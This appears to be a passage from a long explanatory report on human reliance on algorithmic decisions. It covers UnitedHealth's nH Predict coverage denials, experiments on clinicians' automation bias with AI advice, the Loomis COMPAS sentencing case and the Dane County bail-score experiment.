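| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| All Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
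| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The plaintiffs' numbers are consistent with almost any true share of wrong refusals. If insurers reversed only mistakes, the federal numbers show that at least one in six refusals of a nursing facility was wrong, but not that 95% were.

The denials that patients appeal may be wrong more often or less often than the rest. Patients with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to do the paperwork, may be the most likely to appeal, in which case the other denials are more often justified. But patients who are confused, very ill or without family may be the least likely to appeal, however strong their case, and the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counts on this.

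An earlier review by the inspector general avoided the problem by sampling denials rather than appeals. It found that 13% of the requests insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules, as the Senate subcommittee notes. That is far below the 81% success rate of appeals in 2024, which suggests that across all services, people who appeal have much better cases than people who don't. But the 13% covers every kind of care, and the inspector general named care after a hospital stay as one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

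A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF says an insurer may prefer to give in because the case otherwise goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating. In a statement quoted by Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the industry association AHIP said that missing documents explain some denials. An insurer would reverse those once the documents arrived. UnitedHealth received 42% of all appeals of nursing-facility denials and reversed 99.7% of the denials appealed to it, according to Healthcare Dive. This implies that the other 18 insurers reversed about 92% of theirs, so the high rate is not unique to UnitedHealth. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed denials that were reversed ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, probably because insurers differ in how they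 handle appeals as well as in how often they wrongly deny care.

A failed appeal also does not prove that a denial was right. Clemens lost her appeal, so in these statistics UnitedHealth's decision to end her coverage counts as correct.

An insurer could also lower the reversal rate without making better decisions. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. One stated aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid a later reversal, which would be good for patients if the company did this for everyone. If it took extra care only with patients likely to appeal, fewer appeals would succeed, but other patients would still be wrongly denied care.

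The June 2026 reviews include naviHealth's decisions but do not directly address Lokken's claim, because they cover only requests for admission to nursing facilities. naviHealth processed half of these requests and refused 14% of those it handled, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. As LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) points out, the reviews leave out later requests to continue a stay, which facilities make two to four times per patient on average. LeadingAge represents aged-care providers, which have a financial interest in longer stays.

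In a July 2026 letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026), two senators on the subcommittee asked UnitedHealthcare for the missing numbers. They want to know how many patients in nursing facilities received a notice ending coverage, how long they had stayed by then, how many appealed and won, and how soon the company tried again to end coverage for those who won.

nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need, so its error is the gap between the days forecast and the days needed, across all patients. Even a complete count of wrongful denials would not give its error rate, partly because the count would leave out forecasts that were too long, which no patient has a reason to appeal.

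### A record that agrees with the forecast

Measuring that gap is hard because the forecast can influence the length of stay that the facility later records. This is an inference from how the program reportedly works, and nobody has demonstrated it for nH Predict.

Suppose again that half the patients in a group need 14 days and half need 24. The insurer forecasts 19 days, the correct average, and stops paying on day 19. The patients who needed 14 days have already gone home. Of those who need 24, suppose four in five leave on day 19 because they cannot pay, and the rest pay and stay to the end. The average recorded stay is now 17 days. If the company bases each forecast on the previous group's records, it will forecast 17 days for the next group, whose recorded average will be 16.2 days. The group after that will average 15.9 days. The forecast will eventually settle at about 15.7 days,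 although patients still need 19 days on average.

The drift is downwards because ending payment can shorten a stay but never lengthen one. The drift would be much slower in a database of six million patients, and it depends on whether naviHealth adds the stays it manages to the database. But the forecasts can look better than they are even if the company never updates them. If staff meet a 1% target, total days will be within 1% of the forecast total, however bad the forecasts are. Because these self-fulfilling forecasts help determine how long patients stay, comparing them with recorded stays cannot reveal their errors.

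Other outcomes might reveal it, such as falls, returns to hospital and how well patients can look after themselves months later. Some evidence on these outcomes supports the insurers. The Senate subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients received less care after hospital than patients in traditional Medicare but did as well or better; for instance, they returned to hospital less often. Some stays in traditional Medicare may be longer than necessary. But those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and they compare two insurance systems rather than patients with and without a forecast.

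### What the law requires

Under a Medicare rule in force since January 2024, an insurer may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. The insurer may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. It must therefore judge the individual patient's condition and cannot substitute the average stay of similar patients. In February 2024, according to Becker's in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, Medicare's administrators added guidance that algorithms may help predict what patients need but may not alone dictate coverage. A similar California law, in force since January 2025, forbids coverage decisions based solely on AI.

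Because of the words "alone" and "solely", an insurer could argue that it complies whenever a doctor signs the denial, even if the doctor has little time or works under a target. The subcommittee recommended that Medicare tighten its regulations so that predictive technology does not unduly influence human reviewers. Subcommittee members have since asked UnitedHealthcare what policies it has adopted to prevent such influence.

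On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, including those under state insurance and consumer protection laws. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and failed to act in good faith under it. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth used a different kind of claims review from the one their policies promised. They may be able to win on that argument without proving that the forecasts were inaccurate, since a company can break a promise about who decides even when the decisions are good.

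On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. They include the company's analyses of nH Predict, its records of the naviHealth purchase that relate to savings on care, the membership of its internal AI review board, and the performance and pay records of coordinators and medical directors. They also include records of how naviHealth trained and assessed staff on the program, as Herman (2026) reported in STAT. These records should show whether the 1% target existed as STAT described it and what happened to people who missed it, though the judge refused a request for all employee disciplinary records. She also refused to order disclosure of the source code, so the plaintiffs may learn how the company used its forecasts without learning how the program calculates them.

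UnitedHealth had produced more than 60,000 pages when the court extended its deadline to 29 April (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In August the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. They reply in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence years earlier. Expert reports and the motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come.

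## Radiologists given wrong advice: automation bias measured

Researchers who plant wrong advice in an experiment know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it, which they can't do with the records of the Spanish police or UnitedHealth. Clinicians follow wrong advice about half the time in some experiments, but in others they ignore most advice, even when it is right.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

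In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

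| Readers | Advice right | Advice wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misgraded more than half of the images that came with wrong advice. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for a biopsy. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

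The readers could see the image each time, so they had access to evidence against wrong advice. It is harder to say how much of the difference the advice caused. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced readers working alone would have graded 60% of the images correctly, right advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, right advice added 40 points and wrong advice took away 20. The 12 images with wrong advice may also have been harder to grade than the other 28.

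The experiment's error rate was also far higher than a hospital would accept from a working system. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, a group's overall accuracy is

p × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

The advice was correct for 70% of the last 40 images, which gives inexperienced readers an accuracy of 62%. They would reach 74% if 90% of the advice were correct, and 79% if 99% were correct, which is almost as good as with perfect advice. A system that is rarely wrong therefore does little harm in total, even if readers accept most of its mistakes.

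That calculation assumes that readers catch the same share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, but they probably catch a smaller share. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, note that people trust a more accurate system more and so become more prone to automation bias. The experiment may therefore overstate the total harm in practice but understate the chance that a reader follows any one wrong suggestion.

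A Swedish trial called MASAI measured the overall effect of AI support in real screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. Sánchez (2026) reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion*. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If they had often missed cancers because the system did not flag them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Sánchez treats experiments like the one by Dratsch and colleagues as a signal that still needs testing. The trial and the experiments are compatible, because a system can help radiologists find more cancers overall and still mislead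 them on the images it gets wrong.

### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

The missing comparison also makes a well-known trial of ChatGPT's advice harder to interpret. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to look at ChatGPT's advice.

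Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% on average with sound advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would have been about 28 points. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the difference could include the benefit of sound advice as well as the harm of faulty advice. A doctor who would have scored 73% alone, and who scored 73% with faulty advice, missed the help that the other group received but was not misled.

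An older flight simulator study included the comparison group needed to measure the effect of automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine when a faulty automatic checklist advised it, but 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist did too. The automated advice therefore accounted for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made this comparison for doctors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as they talked. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared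 with 38.8% for doctors who could not. About 70% of the matching diagnoses that look like deference may therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

The remaining 17 points could be due to chance in a study this small. The assistant also helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

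### Dermatologists who hardly listened

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found very little deference to an AI system among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists rated the lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI system's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers said the system was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen images.

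The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. If they had copied the system, they would have been right on 19 of the 24 images (79%). When they started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, they changed to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they started with a right answer and then saw wrong advice, they abandoned the right answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%).

In these figures, participants relied little on advice and weren't good at telling when to rely on it. They were, if anything, slightly more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Ignoring right advice left 1,245 wrong answers uncorrected, while following wrong advice caused 82, because right advice was much more common.

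Other people also tend to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them less likely to accept a machine's errors, but they were about as likely as the public to reject its correct advice.

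### Why the results differ

Expertise explains part of the difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed with the experts' view and one with an estimate that did not. Each trainee saw only one version, so the comparison did not depend on some cases being harder than others.

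Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77% of cases with a good estimate and 45% with a bad one. For the cancer cases alone, the figures were 92% and 48%. Trainees in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, were right in 91% and 89% of cases. They also recognised the bad estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the junior trainees.

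*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans, this time with readings done without AI for comparison. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

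Expertise in the particular task probably protects against automation bias. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports that only 10% of 50 general practitioners, who are not skin specialists, correctly disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that studies testing specialists on tasks from their own work found much weaker automation bias or none, whereas much of the strong evidence for the bias came from paid online workers with no knowledge of the subject and no stake in the outcome. General experience is a less reliable protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

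In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, to accept or reject an AI diagnosis and recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients. The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences.

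A nurse can check such a recommendation only by working out the diagnosis, which is not usually a nurse's task, whereas a dermatologist can check an AI system's rating by looking at the same picture again. The dermatologists had also already committed to an answer, so they could ignore the advice without effort, while the nurses had to accept or reject someone else's answer and needed a reason to reject it. Choudhury and colleagues also made more than half the recommendations wrong, so a participant would have done slightly better by rejecting them all than by accepting them all.

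The effect of workload on automation bias is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the literature as inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental load and trust consistently contribute to the bias, and as similarly ambiguous about time pressure. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI and with and without time pressure. Time pressure did not make them adopt wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per patient and the other unlimited time, but the two groups also saw different cases, so the results can't show the effect of the time limit.

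### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias (not looking at the contrary evidence) from strong automation bias (seeing it and deferring anyway), which helps to classify these results.

In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased the number of wrong prescriptions by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the error. Radiologists' eye movements provide more direct evidence of reduced checking. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at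 these cases less often and more briefly.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the pathology experiment for the strong form of automation bias. The experts made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 67 of them they abandoned their own independent assessment for the AI's. The change made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38. Those 38 cases, 7% of all the estimates, are counted as strong automation bias.

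These pathologists may have behaved reasonably. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and knows that a system is right in 85%. If there are only two possible answers and the two make their errors independently, the system is right in 71% of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who always defers will sometimes give up a right answer, but will be right more often overall. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the doctor's confidence is irrelevant, and that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants. That standard is sensible, but the 38 bad changes do not show that the pathologists failed to meet it, and the split between 38 and 29 could easily be due to chance.

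Another of their examples is more convincing. A loan officer judges that an applicant with an irregular income will probably repay, though without much confidence. A scoring system labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on data that included few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. The system's general accuracy is a poor guide here because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this score. A doctor who knew that an asthmatic's low pneumonia risk score reflected the intensive care asthmatics receive would have the same kind of reason for doubt.

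Experimental evidence also suggests that the source of advice can matter more than its content. In a cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, players first judged from another player's record whether that player was likely to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI supposedly advised it. Advice supposedly from an expert had no significant effect.

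### Whether understanding the model helps

If people defer because they cannot see how a model works, a model they can understand should help. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Many developers keep an opaque model and add a second program that explains its outputs in simpler terms. Rudin argues that such explanations are bound to be partly wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Rudin also argues that an accurate explanation can leave out too much. A heat map can mark the parts of an X-ray that a model relied on without showing how the model used them.

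Rudin disputes the usual argument that readable models would lead to more deaths because they predict less accurately than opaque ones. She denies that there is a general trade-off and argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, careful developers can usually build a readable model that is about as accurate. The pneumonia project gives this mixed support, since its neural networks clearly beat logistic regression on one dataset but only narrowly on the larger one. The claim is also harder to apply to images, where the raw data are millions of pixels that mean nothing individually.

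*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested the kind of explanation that Rudin criticises. In this randomised study, 457 American clinicians judged from patient records and chest X-rays whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the model, which could in principle have revealed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the fall without heat maps. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites the 11.3-point fall as a warning against uncritical acceptance of AI.

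Later reviews reach a similar conclusion. Romeo and Conti find that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

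This condition helps explain why heat maps disappoint. A doctor who sees one still has to interpret the X-ray to know whether the model is right. Officers must now give the woman the reasons behind her VioGén score, and these are much easier to check. If she learns that the police recorded no death threats when there were some, she can tell them.

The experiments do not refute Rudin's argument for readable models, because they tested only explanations of opaque ones. Much of her argument also concerns people who examine a model before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia team did, so that doctors do not have to notice its flaws at the bedside.

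### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to make users think before they defer is to have them decide before they see the advice, as Ujué Agudo suggested for the Spanish police. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It should work best against the weak form of automation bias, because people have to look at the evidence to reach their own answer. It does less against the strong form. The pathologists, for example, had made their own assessments and still replaced some good ones with the AI's.

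Deciding first may also make people cling to their own answers. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study decided first, then ignored nine out of ten chances to correct themselves. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so the order may not be the reason. But if it is, deciding first would do more harm than good wherever the model is much better than its users, as it was in that study.

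Another approach is to tell users which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy rate and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

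The traffic light gave the doctors new information as well as a reason to pause, so the trial cannot show that they became more critical. They may instead have followed a second machine that was right more often. This kind of warning would fail where all the models make the same mistake, as they might if they were trained on records of patients who were already receiving treatment.

General warnings are easier to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students imagined that they were clinicians and classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. It reports that warning them about AI errors made them less likely to absorb the AI's bias. This may not work on experienced staff who see the same warning every day.

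There is less evidence that feedback and training help. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and awarded or deducted points. Participants still accepted half the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the right ones, by about 0.8 on a seven-point scale. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken the 20-hour course and still did worse with faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

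Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that developers show the probability of each output and teach users how a system reasons, and that users should feel accountable for their own decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size of automation bias. The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. According to STAT, naviHealth's coordinators were accountable for matching the forecast, which would encourage them to defer to the program however well they understood it.

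All these remedies rely on users who can do the task without the machine, and regular use of the machine may weaken that ability. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop.

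## Bail judges shown a risk score

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before deciding whom to hold for trial or send to prison. In the first field experiment on how they respond, a judge who saw the score departed from it in about a quarter of cases. The best-known legal dispute over such scores arose shortly before the experiment, in a case where nobody could tell whether the score had affected the decision.

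### The Loomis case

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation services manage offenders. COMPAS compares a person's record and interview answers with those of a reference group and rates the risk of a new offence from one to ten on three scales. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

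Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check a score without knowing how the company weighed the facts. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected the argument. Loomis had the score and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could correct wrong entries and argue that other facts outweighed the result, but he could not dispute the weights.

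The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry these warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the score.
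- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
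- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

According to the state's own guidance, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

### Why critics thought the warnings weak

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings would do little to make judges sceptical. They do not name the critical studies or say how strong the criticism is, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Judges cannot work this out themselves, because the formula is secret and most of them lack the training. Lawmakers and legal bodies also encourage judges to use such tools, and people's judgements tend to move towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak,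 an effect called anchoring. The comment favours excluding secret tools, or restricting them until more studies exist. *Algorithmic Injustice*, published by the law school of the University of North Carolina, also argues that warning labels did not protect defendants' rights.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion supports this criticism. She agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked and received few answers. They had also refused a brief that Northpointe offered to file.

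The warning about minority offenders shows how hard such advice is to act on. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Both sides' figures could have been right, because a score can be equally reliable for two groups and still produce different rates of false alarms.

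Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of every 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk reoffend, and 60% of those who reoffend were labeled high risk. But the program wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that no model can satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, which is rare. A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" does not learn which measure the studies used or whether to adjust the score.

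The trial judge later said that Loomis's sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. That may be true, but nobody can check it for a single defendant, because the judge can't sentence him again without having seen the score. Researchers can check whether scores change judges' decisions across many defendants if they randomly choose which scores a judge sees.

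### An experiment in Dane County

James Greiner of Harvard Law School, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues ran such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It covered the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return) or require cash bail. Some people pay the bail and go home, and those who cannot pay stay in jail.

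The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures developed from past cases. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from one to six, and flags a risk of new violent crime. A fixed set of rules then combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of risk, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has a published method.

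*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the assignment worked. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for every one. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on; if it was odd, the judge received no printout. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record.

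The researchers then recorded whether each person missed a court date, was arrested for a new crime or was arrested for a violent one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. An earlier version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives these counts.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
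|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Decision matched recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so the printout accounts for only about 6 of the 75 points of agreement. A judge who ordered cash bail at the same overall rate, but picked the people at random, would have matched the recommendation about 57% of the time. Spain's police records lack a comparison with decisions made without the score, which is why the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén scores is so hard to interpret.

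The judge ordered cash bail about as often with the printout (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), but the printout slightly changed who received it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge decided against it 57% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 48% of the time after seeing it.

One hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests why that effect is small. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had allegedly punched his fiancée and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The official presiding called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. If the score matters mainly in close calls, it can change only a few decisions, the ones where either choice is easiest to defend.

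### Errors that nobody sees

A judge may release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and this error appears in the records. A judge may also demand cash from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, but records cannot show this error because that person did not receive one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes a judge's total number of errors impossible to count.

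Ben-Michael and colleagues instead measured how the number of errors changed when the judge saw the score. Suppose 2,000 people are split at random into two groups of 1,000. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 200 are arrested again and 550 are not. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 190 are arrested again and 560 are not. Because the split is random, each group should contain about the same number of people, S, who would not be arrested again if released. The judge needlessly demands cash bail from S − 550 of them without the score and from S − 560 with it. The score therefore prevents 10 needless demands for cash, whatever S is, as well as 10 new arrests.

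The comparison is valid only if the printout affects defendants through the bail decision alone. It would fail if judges told people their scores and that changed how they behaved. The definition of an error is also limited, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. It counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime with or without it, even though the bail did not prevent the crime.

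In the real data, seeing the score did not measurably improve the judge's decisions on missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. It also did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override. The researchers then looked for a rule about when to show the score. The best rule they found would have shown it only for people with many risk factors and reduced the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point.

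A null result from 1,891 cases does not rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, though adjusting for defendants' characteristics would narrow it somewhat. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the same judge decided cases in both groups, so the result may not apply to judges in general. A judge who has seen hundreds of printouts may also learn which kinds of defendants score high and use that knowledge when there is no printout, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike.

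The county ended randomization before it had the trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. Ending randomization also removed the comparison group, so nobody can repeat the test on later defendants.

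### The score without the judge

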